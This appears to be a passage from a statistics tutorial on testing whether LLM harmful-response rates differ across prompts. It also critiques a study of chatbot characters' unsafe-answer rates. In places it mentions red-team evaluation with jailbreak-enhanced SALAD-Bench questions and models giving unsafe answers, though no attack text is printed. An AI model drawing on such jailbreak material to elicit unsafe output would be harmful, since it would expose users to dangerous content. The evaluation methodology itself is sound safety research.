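Six bins leave four degrees of freedom. The requirement that the bin counts add up to 100 removes one, and estimating p̂ from the same data removes another. (Strictly, if the evaluator estimated p̂ before binning, the correct distribution lies somewhere between those with four and five degrees of freedom.) Fisher uses a record of dice throws in 12 classes to show the effect of estimating the extra parameter. If the dice are assumed to be fair, their probabilities are known in advance, and the test has 11 degrees of freedom and rejects decisively. If they are assumed to have an unknown but constant bias, the test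 has 10, and the p-value is between 0.2 and 0.3. The throws therefore fit a binomial model with loaded dice.

In *chi square observed and expected*, from the statistics package SimFIT, 500 coin tosses in sets of five gave 238 heads. Each set can have 0 to 5 heads, so there are six bins and four degrees of freedom. The statistic is 1.53 and the p-value is 0.82, but the program warns that the expected numbers of sets with 0 and 5 heads are below 5.

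### How the choice of bins changes the result

Counts are whole numbers, so there is no doubt about which count a prompt has. But the evaluator still chooses which counts to pool, and this can decide the outcome. Suppose a test of 100 prompts produces each of the ten counts from the worked example ten times: ten prompts with 9 harmful responses, ten with none, and so on. The pooled rate is again 15%. Here is the histogram test on those same counts with three sets of bins:

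| Bins | Smallest expected number | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2, 3, 4 or more | 24.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.052 |
| 0–1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or more | 6.7 | 15.2 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or more | 2.2 | 49.8 | 6 | 0.000000005 |

The chi-squared test does not reject the binomial at the 5% level with coarse bins, but rejects it overwhelmingly with the finest bins. Coarse bins group a prompt with 9 harmful responses with one that has 4, which loses the information that 9 is far out in the tail. The finest bins keep that information but break the rule of 5, and small expected numbers can inflate the statistic. A separate bin for a count of 9, where the binomial predicts 0.1 prompts, would alone add about 900 to the statistic. The homogeneity test doesn't require choosing bins, and for these counts it gives X² = 235 on 99 degrees of freedom, with a p-value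 far below one in a billion.

There is no agreed way to choose the bins. NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test*, a page in its statistics handbook, says that the number and definition of the groups affect the test's power, but gives only rules of thumb for choosing them. One rule, 2K^(2/5) groups for K observations, suggests about 13 groups for 100 prompts. Another requires at least five observations in each group. Counts out of 20 at a rate of 15% can't satisfy both rules, because nearly all the prompts fall on seven or eight values. Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora (2020), in *A Chi-square Goodness-of-Fit Test for Continuous Distributions against a known Alternative*, also say that power depends crucially on the binning, though they study continuous measurements, where the boundaries can go anywhere. An evaluator should therefore fix the bins before seeing the counts and report them with the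 result. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether other bins would have changed the conclusion.

### Why the histogram test needs many prompts

The sample size for the histogram test is the number of prompts. In the ten-prompt example, even the most common count, 3, should occur only 2.4 times. No split into two bins gives both an expected number of at least 5, and two bins would leave zero degrees of freedom anyway. At a rate of 15% with 20 responses per prompt, it takes at least 21 prompts to fill three bins (0–2, 3, and 4 or more) and get one degree of freedom. Collecting 2,000 responses to each of the ten prompts wouldn't help the histogram test, because there would still be only ten observations, but it would make the homogeneity test far more sensitive.

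Even with many prompts, the histogram test is less likely than the homogeneity test to detect ordinary differences in rates. If half of 100 prompts have a rate of 10% and half have 20%, with 20 responses per prompt, the homogeneity test rejects roughly 75% of the time and the histogram test with six bins only about 40%. The homogeneity test has more power here because it depends only on the variance of the counts, which unequal rates increase, while the histogram test's power is spread over all departures from the binomial shape.

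That breadth is useful when the counts have roughly the variance a binomial predicts but a differently shaped distribution. In an artificial case, 93 prompts have exactly 3 harmful responses and 7 have 9. X² is only 83 on 99 degrees of freedom, so the homogeneity test does not reject. But a binomial with the same average would put only about 23 prompts at 3, and the histogram test strongly rejects. Such counts can't plausibly come from independent trials, since even prompts with identical rates would not produce so many equal counts.

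The histogram test also rejects when counts vary too little. The 100 identical characters with one shared question list had a dispersion factor of 0.36, so they would produce an X² of about 36 on 99 degrees of freedom and a p-value close to 1. Fisher warns that a p-value above 0.999 disproves the hypothesis as definitely as one of 0.001. A tester who looks only for large values of X² would mistake such a result for an excellent fit.

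In some real evaluations, failure rates differ so much across prompts that the choice of test hardly matters. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports 25 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, without a safety prompt, to each of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The judge marked 485 of the 7,825 responses as failures (6.2%), all from 57 prompts. If every prompt had a 6.2% failure rate, about 63 prompts would be expected to have no failures, but 256 had none. In a chi-squared test with bins for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more failures per prompt, the zero bin alone would add about 588 to the statistic, and a total of 9.5 is enough to reject equal rates.

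These totals also set a minimum for the homogeneity statistic X², which is smallest when the 485 failures are spread as evenly as possible over the 57 prompts, at 8 or 9 each. The minimum is about 2,330 on 312 degrees of freedom, compared with a 5% threshold of about 354, so the dispersion factor is at least 7.5.

### What a rejection means

A significant homogeneity test means the counts vary more than independent trials at one shared rate would plausibly produce. If the trials were independent, at least one prompt has a different rate from the others. It doesn't follow that all ten rates differ, or even that most do.

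The test doesn't identify which prompts are unusual. In the ten-prompt example, prompt 6 stands out, but the test gives no p-value for its contribution of 14.1, and singling it out because it had the highest count requires a correction for having looked at all ten. The test also doesn't explain why a prompt differs. The wording may get around the model's training, or the judge may misread answers on that topic. If the trials were not independent, the rates may not differ at all.

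As Fisher points out, X² doesn't measure how much the rates differ either, because, like the dispersion factor, it grows with the number of responses. If the ten prompts had 200 responses each and the same percentages, X² would be 235 instead of 23.5.

Gurvich and Naumova regard this growth as a flaw. In one of their examples, two groups split 22 to 18 and 18 to 22, which gives X² = 0.8 and no significant difference. Multiplying every number by 1,000 gives X² = 800. They argue that scale doesn't affect whether the rows of a table are proportional, so a valid statistic should not change, and they conclude that the test can't be used to check proportionality in general. But the null hypothesis is about the underlying rates, not the observed ones. If the underlying rates are equal, a gap of 55% to 45% is easy to get by chance with 40 people per group and practically impossible with 40,000, so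 X² should be larger in the second case.

Their example illustrates a practical mistake. They suggest that the small table might be recording cases in thousands, but the formula needs the actual number of independent trials. If an evaluator enters the ten prompts' percentages (10, 15, 5 and so on) as counts out of 100, X² comes out at 118, five times the correct value.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

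The nine prompts left after removing prompt 6 had an X² of 9.7 on 8 degrees of freedom (p = 0.29), which is consistent with a shared rate of about 12% but doesn't establish one. If four of them had a true rate of 7% and the other five 15%, X² would average about 11, still well below the 15.5 needed to reject equal rates, so a value of 9.7 would be no more surprising than if the rates were equal. Klein and Linton simulated a larger gap, with three groups of 60 trials, two at a rate of 5% and one at 15%, and Pearson's test failed to detect the difference about half the time.

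A high p-value does not show that the rates are equal. Fisher calls it a fallacy to believe that a higher p-value verifies the hypothesis more satisfactorily. Equal rates can produce a p-value of 0.3 or 0.9, and unequal rates can too when there is little data. To argue that the rates are nearly equal, an evaluator has to estimate how far apart they could be and show that even the largest plausible difference is too small to matter.

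Pooling trials because a homogeneity test was not significant has caused problems in medicine. Park describes a 2007 analysis by Nissen and Wolski that combined trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to estimate its heart risks. The homogeneity test was not significant, so they used a method that assumes the effect is the same in every trial. But more than 80% of the control groups had no deaths, and the test performs poorly on such sparse data. Two very large trials also dominated the combined result. Park reports that a method allowing the effect to vary between trials gave conflicting results, and that statisticians have since agreed it was the better choice.

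## Overdispersion tests, rare harmful responses and power

The homogeneity test allows for any pattern of unequal rates. An evaluator who assumes a specific pattern, usually the beta-binomial distribution, can design a test for that pattern and calculate in advance how many responses the test needs.

### The beta-binomial distribution

Suppose each prompt's rate θ_i is a random draw from a beta distribution, as in Young-Xu and Chan's model of drug side effects. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of its curve. Averaging the binomial probabilities over all possible rates gives

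P(y) = C(n, y) B(α+y, β+n−y) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in any statistics package. The mean is np, with p = α/(α+β), and the variance is

Var(y) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(α+β+1)

This is the earlier variance formula for unequal rates, with the intraclass correlation ρ now determined by α and β. When α+β is large, the rates cluster near p and the distribution approaches the binomial. When α+β is close to 0, nearly every prompt has a rate near 0 or 1.

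For example, α = 7.5 and β = 42.5 give an average rate of 15% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between prompts. Both values are the same when half the prompts have a rate of 10% and half have a rate of 20%. With 20 responses to each of 100 prompts, this beta-binomial predicts 6.6 prompts with no harmful responses and 4.5 with seven or more, while a binomial with a 15% rate for every prompt predicts 3.9 and 2.2.

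There is no theoretical reason to expect that rates across prompts follow a beta distribution. According to *A new Bernstein-binomial model for fitting finite discrete data with over-dispersion* (2026), the main reason for choosing it is that the beta and the binomial combine into an explicit formula, which keeps the calculations easy. Other models sometimes fit better. In *Investigating the General Guidelines for Modeling Extra-Dispersed Proportion Data*, Saha fitted the beta-binomial and several other models to four groups of animal litters from a toxicology experiment. The beta-binomial never had the best score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, but it was within 3 points of the best model in every group. The zero-inflated binomial, which assumes that some units never produce the event and the rest share one rate, did worse than the beta-binomial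 in all four groups, although its assumption may seem closer to a safety evaluation in which most prompts never produce a harmful response.

The beta-binomial fits a much larger data set well. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (Hjort, 2026) analyses the number of girls among the first eight children in each of 38,495 families in nineteenth-century Saxony. The binomial predicts 192 families with eight boys and 117 with eight girls, but there were 264 and 161. The beta-binomial predicts 256 and 161. Over the whole histogram, its one extra parameter reduces the goodness-of-fit statistic from about 160 to about 14. In the fitted beta-binomial, the probability of a girl has a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between families. But a model in which each child's sex depends slightly on the previous child's fits equally well, so the good fit doesn't prove that the probability differs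 between families.

### Tarone's test

If prompts have different rates, two responses to the same prompt will agree more often than they would under a shared rate. One possible test is therefore to measure how often pairs of responses to the same prompt agree.

The score for a pair of responses to the same prompt is (x − p̂)(y − p̂) / [p̂(1 − p̂)], where x and y are 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and p̂ is the pooled rate. In the ten-prompt example, where p̂ is 0.15, two harmful responses score 5.67, two harmless ones 0.18, and a mixed pair −1. If all prompts share the rate of 15% and trials are independent, the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and scores of different pairs are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of their total is the square root of the number of pairs.

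Twenty responses make 190 pairs, so ten prompts have 1,900. In 60 of them both responses are harmful, in 1,390 both are harmless, and 450 are mixed, for a total score of 135.3. Dividing by √1,900, or 43.6, gives 3.1. (Prompt 6, with its nine harmful responses, supplies 36 of the 60 harmful pairs.)

Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a test that amounts to this calculation. The usual formula doesn't require counting pairs:

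Z = [Σ(y_i − n_i p̂)² / (p̂(1−p̂)) − Σn_i] / √(2Σn_i(n_i−1))

For the ten prompts, the squared deviations sum to 60, and 60/0.1275 is 470.6. Subtracting the 200 responses leaves 270.6, and dividing by √7,600, or 87.2, again gives Z = 3.1. With many prompts, Z follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis. Only large positive values are evidence of overdispersion, so the p-value is the area under the normal curve above 3.1, or about 0.001. Software that reports a two-sided p-value doubles this figure.

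This is a score test, which measures how steeply the likelihood (the probability a model assigns to the observed counts) starts to rise as ρ increases from 0. That slope depends only on the fit of the null model, so the evaluator needs p̂ but doesn't have to fit a beta-binomial. Tarone showed that the test is optimal in large samples against beta-binomial alternatives, and that the optimal tests against a general class of other mixtures are also closely related to the binomial variance test. The shape of the beta curve therefore matters much less for detecting small differences between rates than for describing them.

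The binomial variance test is the homogeneity test under another name, since X² compares the observed variance of the counts with the binomial variance. When every prompt has n responses, Tarone's statistic is just X² on a different scale:

Z = (X² − K)/√(2K) × √(n/(n−1))

The two tests then rank any two data sets in the same order. Their p-values for the ten prompts, 0.001 and 0.005, differ only because one comes from a normal table and the other from a chi-squared table. With ten prompts, the normal table is the worse approximation because it ignores the long right tail of X². This hardly matters at the 5% level, where the threshold for X² is 17.2 with the normal table and 16.9 with the chi-squared table, but it makes very small p-values too small.

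The tests can disagree when prompts have different numbers of responses. X² measures each prompt's deviation in standard deviations and weights all prompts equally. Tarone's test multiplies the square of this standardized deviation by n_i, so a prompt with 40 responses gets four times the weight of one with 10. This makes it better than X² at detecting an unusual prompt with many responses, but worse at detecting one with few.

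### The likelihood-ratio test and its halved p-value

An evaluator can also fit the binomial and beta-binomial models and compare their likelihoods. For the ten prompts, the best beta-binomial makes the counts about 10 times as probable as the best binomial does. Fitting a separate rate to each prompt made the counts 117,000 times as probable, but that uses nine extra parameters, while the beta-binomial adds only one. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the beta-binomial and the binomial is 4.6. A chi-squared table with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.031, and the correct large-sample value is half that, about 0.016.

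The p-value is halved because ρ can't be negative in a beta-binomial. The R package *Analysis of Overdispersed Data* (Lesnoff and Lancelot, 2023) builds this restriction into its fitting function. The null value, ρ = 0, therefore lies on the edge of the allowed range. When the counts vary less than a binomial predicts, the best-fitting ρ is 0, the two models coincide, and the statistic is exactly 0. If the null hypothesis is true and there are many prompts, this happens about half the time. In the other half, the statistic follows the usual chi-squared distribution. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) traces this 50:50 mixture to a 1954 result by Chernoff. Using the mixture lowers the 5% threshold from 3.84 to 2.71.

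Some software doesn't make this correction. The documentation for sensR's *betabin*, another R function, warns that its one-degree-of-freedom test of overdispersion probably gives p-values that are "a little too large". For large samples they are exactly double the correct value, so a reported p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 should be below 0.05.

With few prompts, even the halved p-value tends to be too large. The best-fitting ρ is positive only when X² exceeds K, but X² averages about K−1 under the null hypothesis. With ten prompts, the statistic is then 0 about 65% of the time, rather than 50%. The mixture often holds for independent, identically distributed data but can fail in more complicated models. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews tests for variation between groups in linear mixed models, where the limiting distribution is generally different. An evaluator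 who is unsure can simulate binomial counts at the pooled rate a few thousand times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the observed value. Hjort did this for the variance ratio of the Saxon families.

### When harmful responses are rare

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator may find only a handful of harmful responses. Suppose an evaluator sends each of 500 prompts to a model ten times, and a judge marks 5 of the 5,000 responses as harmful. If two of the five come from the same prompt, that prompt may be more likely than the others to elicit harmful responses, or the two may share a prompt by chance.

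The pooled rate is 0.1%, so the expected number of harmful responses per prompt is 0.01. X² is 695.7 on 499 degrees of freedom, and the chi-squared table gives a p-value of about 0.00000001. Two harmful responses from one prompt would lead the evaluator to report overwhelming evidence that the prompts differ.

A permutation test, which shuffles the harmful labels among all the responses, gives a more sensible answer. If all prompts share a rate and trials are independent, the five labels are equally likely to fall on any five of the 5,000 responses, so the p-value is the share of shuffles in which X² is at least 695.7. (The observed arrangement should count as one of the shuffles, so that the p-value is never 0.)

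The exact p-value for this example can be calculated by hand. The first harmful label can fall on any response. The second falls on a different prompt from the first with probability 4,990/4,999, the third avoids both of those prompts with probability 4,980/4,998, and so on. All five fall on different prompts with probability 0.982, so at least two share a prompt with probability 0.018. Any such arrangement gives an X² of 695.7 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.018. This is below 5%, but it is much weaker evidence than a p-value of one in a hundred million, and it disappears if the judge mislabelled just one of the two harmful responses that share a prompt.

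The chi-squared approximation fails here because X² can take only a few values. It is 495.5 if the five harmful responses come from five different prompts, and each pair from the same prompt adds 200. A chi-squared variable with 499 degrees of freedom is continuous and has a standard deviation of about 32, so an increase of 200 is almost impossible under the approximation, but it happens nearly 2% of the time under the binomial null.

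Here are the p-values from each method for both examples:

| Method | Ten prompts, 30 harmful of 200 | 500 prompts, 5 harmful of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared table | 0.005 | 0.00000001 |
| Tarone's Z, normal table | 0.001 | 0.00000000003 |
| Likelihood ratio, halved | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Shuffled labels | about 0.005 | 0.018 |

For the ten prompts, every method rejects equal rates at the 5% level. In the rare-harm example, Tarone's test is even less accurate than the chi-squared test because it takes its p-value from a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail. An evaluator can keep Tarone's Z but replace the normal table by shuffling the labels and recalculating Z each time. This gives a p-value of 0.018, the same as for X², because Z and X² rank the arrangements identically.

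In sparse data, a test that uses a chi-squared table can reject a true null hypothesis too rarely or too often. With exactly five harmful responses, X² exceeds the 5% threshold only when at least two come from the same prompt, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis 1.8% of the time. With ten, two from the same prompt are again enough for rejection, and the rate rises to 7.8%.

### Which tests hold up on sparse data

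Klein and Linton reviewed nine tests of equal rates and simulated seven of them, leaving out G and an exact test that takes too much computation. They used twelve settings in which all groups had the same rate except possibly the last. In each setting, they generated 10,000 data sets for every size of the gap between the last group's rate and the others'.

In five of the settings, Pearson's chi-squared test had a false-positive rate between 9% and 20% at a nominal level of 5%. The shared rate in these settings was 0.1% or 0.8%, and group sizes ranged from 20 to 2,560 trials. Rarity alone didn't cause the excess false positives, because when all groups had 2,560 trials, the false-positive rate stayed between 4% and 5% even at a shared rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who collects the same number of responses to every prompt therefore avoids part of the problem, but can still get misleadingly tiny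 p-values like those in the 500-prompt example.

A newer test by Paul and Deng, designed for sparse data, did worst, rejecting a true null hypothesis about two-thirds of the time in two of the settings with unequal groups. A test by Potthoff and Whittinghill, which, like Tarone's, is aimed at beta-distributed rates, always had a false-positive rate below 5%, often far below, but it missed many real differences.

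Three tests performed adequately in every setting. The first is the exact conditional test, which fixes the total number of harmful responses and sums the probabilities of all arrangements with an X² at least as large as the observed one. Shuffling the labels approximates this test, and Klein and Linton used 10,000 random tables wherever the full sum was too long. The second, by Nass, rescales X² so that its mean and variance match those of the exact conditional distribution. The third, by Xu, compares the spread between groups with an estimate of chance variation and uses a normal approximation that suits data with many small groups.

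Nass's correction matches the mean and variance, but this can't reproduce the shape of a distribution with only a few possible values. As a result, it gives a p-value of about 0.00000000003 in the 500-prompt example. This problem doesn't appear in false-positive rates at the 5% level. When the evaluation has only a few harmful responses, shuffling is safer and takes very little computing time.

The choice between the exact test and Xu's test depends on which group has the unusual rate. In one setting with eight groups, Klein and Linton raised the rate of the largest group from 0.1% to 0.7%. Xu's test detected the difference 80% of the time and the exact test only 22%. When they instead raised the rate of the smallest group from 0.1% to 5.1%, the exact test detected it 66% of the time and Xu's 28%. With equal group sizes, the two tests performed about the same.

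Park proposes a different repair, which keeps X² but replaces its variance. A chi-squared table treats the variance of X² as about 2K. If the shared rate p is known, the variance is

Σ [2 − 6/n_i + 1/(n_i p(1−p))]

The last term grows very large when harmful responses are rare. In Park's simulation of 40 groups with very unequal sizes, this correction lowered the false-positive rate from 19.6% to 6.0%. But in practice we estimate the harmful-response rate from the same counts, and if all groups are the same size, this removes most of the extra variance. The corrected test then gives p-values that are too large. For the 500 prompts, it gives about 0.19, ten times the exact value.

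### How much data a test needs

Before collecting any responses, an evaluator can calculate how large the differences between units must be for a test to have a good chance of detecting them. With 100 units, 50 trials each and an average rate of 65%, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points even if all units have the same true rate.

The homogeneity test has 99 degrees of freedom and rejects at the 5% level when X² exceeds 123.2. If the rates differ, X² behaves roughly like a chi-squared variable multiplied by the dispersion factor φ. A chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom exceeds 87.0 about 80% of the time, so 80% power requires φ to be at least 123.2/87.0, or 1.42. Since φ = 1 + 49ρ, ρ must be at least 0.0085. Multiplying ρ by p(1−p), which is 0.2275, gives a variance of 0.00193 between units, or a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points.

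The same calculation gives the power for other differences:

| Standard deviation of the true rates | Power |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 15% |
| 3 percentage points | 37% |
| 4 percentage points | 69% |
| 5 percentage points | 92% |
| 6 percentage points | 99% |

The test can detect a spread of 4.4 points despite 6.7 points of noise because it combines 100 units. A non-significant result from this design would be good evidence against a standard deviation of 6 points, but almost no evidence against one of 2 points.

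The evaluator can also divide the same 5,000 trials differently:

| Design | Standard deviation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 500 units, 10 trials each | 6.5 percentage points |
| 100 units, 50 trials each | 4.4 percentage points |
| 20 units, 250 trials each | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10 units, 500 trials each | 3.1 percentage points |

The test is more sensitive with fewer units and more trials per unit, because the dispersion factor grows with n−1. But the gain from going below 20 units is tiny, and ten prompts are a poor sample of everything users might ask. If only one prompt in 50 is unusually dangerous, a set of ten will probably not contain one.

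Tests have much less power when harmful responses are rare. In the earlier example of 500 prompts with ten responses each, suppose the average rate is 0.1%. If half the prompts never produce a harmful response and the other half have a rate of 0.2%, the chance that any prompt produces at least two harmful responses is about 4%, compared with about 2% if all the rates are equal. No test could reliably distinguish these cases with so few harmful responses. If five prompts instead have a rate of 10% and the others never produce a harmful response, the average is the same, but the chance that at least one prompt produces two or more rises to 78%. With few harmful responses, a test can therefore detect only strong concentration. Moderate differences are easy to miss even with many more trials. In Klein and Linton's setting of 40 groups with 2,560 trials each, Pearson's test detected a difference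 only 55% of the time when one group had a rate of 0.4% and the rest had a rate of 0.1%.

At the other extreme, a test with enough trials will reject equal rates because of differences too small to matter. Suppose half of 100 prompts have a rate of 64.5% and the other half 65.5%. With 50 responses per prompt, the homogeneity test would almost never detect the difference. With 10,000 per prompt, X² would average about 209 and the p-value would typically be around one in a billion, even though the prompts would be equally dangerous for almost any practical purpose.

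More units have a similar effect. The variance of the Saxon family counts is only 1.081 times the binomial variance. Hjort calculates that this ratio would become significant at the 5% level with about 750 families and at the 1% level with about 1,500, and with the 38,495 families in the data it leaves no doubt. The spread between families is 5.4 percentage points in all three cases, so the evaluator needs to decide how large a spread would matter before looking at the p-value.

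## A study that used the test: do chatbot characters differ in safety?

The power calculation for 100 units with 50 trials each and an average rate of 65% has the dimensions of a real evaluation. In a study of character platforms presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wei and colleagues asked each of 3,200 chatbot characters 50 questions, and their judge marked about 65% of the answers unsafe. They used the histogram goodness-of-fit test to check whether characters on the same platform were equally safe, and concluded that they differed on all 16 platforms. That conclusion is probably right, but the best evidence for it comes from other parts of the study.

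### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

A character on these platforms is mostly text. On Character.AI, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a creator has to enter a name and a greeting and can add a description and a longer definition. The site feeds these fields to a language model. Characters on one platform may therefore share a model and differ only in their text, so it isn't obvious that they would differ in safety.

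The 16 platforms range from Character.AI and JanitorAI, with over 100 million monthly visits each, to Botify AI, with about 500,000. On each, Wei and colleagues picked 100 of the most popular characters and 100 others at random from the default listing, with roughly equal numbers of male and female characters.

Wei and colleagues used the 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions from *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a safety benchmark that sorts harmful questions into 16 categories such as fraud, defamation and adult content. To make these, Li and colleagues applied jailbreak methods to harmful questions that models did not usually reject, which gave about 240,000 candidates. They kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of the models they tried.

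The questions already contain jailbreaks, so it is hard to accept Wei and colleagues' claim that they stayed close to ordinary use by adding no jailbreak prompts of their own. The 65% figure comes from a deliberately difficult test, and ordinary users would probably see fewer unsafe answers. This matters less for comparing characters, since their questions all came from the same pool.

Wei and colleagues split the 5,000 questions at random into lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list, so each question went to only one popular character. They then reshuffled the questions for the random set of characters. They started a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user writes. MD-Judge, the benchmark's own judge model, scored the two answers as one combined text, so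 the pair counts as one trial.

A character thus had two chances to produce something unsafe. If each answer were independently unsafe 40% of the time, and one unsafe answer made the whole trial unsafe, 64% of trials would count as unsafe. The real increase is probably smaller, since two answers to the same question tend to agree. The binomial baseline still applies because each pair gives a single yes-or-no result.

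The average unsafe rate was 65.1% on the platforms and 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joyland had the highest rate (80%) and LoveScape the lowest (just under 39%) among the platforms, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. It is unclear whether Wei and colleagues also asked the general-purpose models each question twice. If they asked only once, the platforms' second chance to give an unsafe answer accounts for part of the gap.

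### The simulated characters

The test is based on the argument that if characters are equally safe and get random question lists, their scores should follow a binomial distribution. Even among 100 identical characters with a rate of 0.65, the lowest score would typically be about 0.48 and the highest about 0.80.

Wei and colleagues checked the argument with a simulation. They took a general-purpose model's answers to the 5,000 questions and randomly divided them into 100 lists of 50, as if 100 identical characters had each answered one list. The lists' scores followed a binomial distribution. The paper's appendix plots them for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

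This addresses the objection that some characters scored badly because they happened to get more dangerous questions. The general-purpose models' rates were close to zero in some categories and much higher in others, but random assignment still spread the dangerous questions evenly enough. The same applies to questions the judge tends to misjudge. Many evaluations that compare groups lack this check.

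But the simulation was almost certain to give this result. Randomly dividing any fixed set of 5,000 labels into lists of 50 gives counts with about 99% of the binomial variance, however the labels were produced. Even the answers of 100 very different characters would pass if they were shuffled together first. So the simulation rules out the question lists as a source of overdispersion, but it can't detect anything that affects all 50 answers of one character.

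For example, Wei and colleagues asked the questions one by one, which took about a week per platform. If a platform changed its model during that week, and they had finished some characters before starting others, identical characters would get different scores. A stricter control would be to create 100 copies of one character on the platform and test them the same way as the real ones. This seems feasible on Character.AI, which lets creators keep a character private.

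### What "p < 0.001" leaves out

The only result the appendix gives for this test is a p-value below 0.001 on each of the 16 platforms. It omits the chi-squared statistic, the degrees of freedom, the bins, the fitted rate, and whether the test on each platform used 100 characters or all 200.

The missing bins matter because a score out of 50 can take 51 values, most of them very unlikely under any one binomial. If Wei and colleagues gave each value its own bin, then with 100 characters and a rate of 65%, a single character with a score of 0.38 would add about 160 to the statistic, enough for a p-value below 0.001. Yet even if all 100 characters had the same rate, at least one would score that low almost 1% of the time. A chance low score could therefore explain one rejection, but not 16 out of 16.

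A bigger omission is the size of the differences. In a homogeneity test of 100 characters at a rate of 65%, a p-value of exactly 0.001 corresponds to a dispersion factor of about 1.5, or a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between the characters' true rates. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the dispersion factor would be nearly 6 and the p-value far smaller, but the appendix entry would still be "p < 0.001". Platforms where the choice of character hardly matters may therefore look the same in these results as platforms where it matters a great deal.

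Wei and colleagues have published all 160,000 answers with the judge's ratings, so anyone can calculate the dispersion factor for each platform.

### Which characters scored higher

The study's other results give a better idea of how much characters differ. Popular characters had a higher average score than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on 8 of them and was at most about 0.1. Adult-mode characters scored higher than ordinary ones on all 9 platforms that had both, and significantly higher on 5.

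To compare other traits, Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's occupation, age, appearance, personality and so on from its public profile. The authors agreed with 96 of the 100 characters' labels that they checked by hand. They then subtracted each platform's overall score from its characters' scores, so that they could pool characters from all 16 platforms. The last column of this table compares the group averages with 0.067, the standard error of one character's score (the 6.7 percentage points of noise in the earlier power calculation):

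| Group of characters | Average difference from the platform's score | As a multiple of 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex workers, villains, criminal group members, adult content creators | above +0.15 | more than 2.2 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt personalities | about +0.13 | 1.9 |
| Enemies of the user | +0.082 | 1.2 |
| Overweight | +0.048 | 0.7 |
| Tall | +0.030 | 0.4 |
| Strong | +0.024 | 0.4 |
| Acquaintances of the user | −0.047 | 0.7 |
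| Weak | −0.083 | 1.2 |
| Children | −0.097 | 1.4 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic personalities | about −0.10 | 1.5 |

Occupation was significantly related to the score in 14 of the 16 harm categories, while race had almost no connection with it. Wei and colleagues ran 170 such tests, comparing each of ten traits with the overall score and the 16 category scores. They mention no correction for running so many. If no trait mattered, about 8 or 9 of the tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but more than half were.

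These results are stronger evidence than the histogram test that characters differ. Neither chance nor a change of model in the middle of the week would be expected to make a character's score vary with the occupation in its profile. The results don't show which trait is responsible, though. Child characters are never in adult mode, which may account for some of their lower score, and Wei and colleagues suggest that creators who describe a character as strong may also make it violent.

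A smaller evaluation, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect of personality. It tested three Character.AI characters on the platform's default model. Each had 120 conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis, and a judge model counted the harmful behaviours in each conversation. There were at least five in 102 of the conversations with a character called Best Friend (85.0%), 104 with Bully Cheerleader (86.7%) and 111 with Therapist (92.5%). The homogeneity test gives X² = 3.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.17. But with only three characters, all with rates close to the maximum, even fairly large differences would be hard to detect.

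### The noise in one character's score

With a standard error of 0.067, a 95% confidence interval for one character's score extends about 0.13 on either side. The scores of two characters with the same true rate will differ by 0.1 or more about one time in three.

Most of the group differences in the table are smaller than this interval. Suppose one character has a true rate of 65% and a child character's true rate is 9.7 percentage points lower. If each answers 50 questions, the child's observed rate will still be as high or higher nearly 20% of the time.

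Averages over groups are far more precise. Wei and colleagues left out any group with less than 1% of the characters, so each remaining group has at least about 32 characters. In a group of that size, the noise from asking only 50 questions per character shrinks to about 0.012. Differences between the characters in a group add more uncertainty. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the group average would be about 0.027. An excess of 0.15 for villains would still be clear, but an excess of 0.048 for overweight characters would not be, unless the group was much larger than the minimum.

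In a talk on the study, Wei and colleagues argued that safety is a trade-off with authenticity, since users expect some characters to be unsafe in some respects. They proposed that platforms document each character's safety and let users choose. Fifty questions per character are too few to document safety precisely. A platform would need about 350 per character to measure a rate near 65% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence.

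### Predicting which characters are unsafe

Platforms have hundreds of thousands of characters and can't test them all, so Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a character's test result from its profile. They labelled a character "unsafer" if its score was more than one standard deviation above the mean and "safer" if below the mean, and dropped those in between. The best of six algorithms reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged characters that really are unsafer) and recall (the share of unsafer characters that the classifier flags), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

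How good 0.81 is depends on the mix of characters in the test data. Wei and colleagues balanced the two classes for training, but don't make clear whether they did so for testing. A classifier that flagged every character would get 0.67 if the test classes were balanced and about 0.4 if they weren't. Since 0.81 is higher than both, the profile does carry information about the score.

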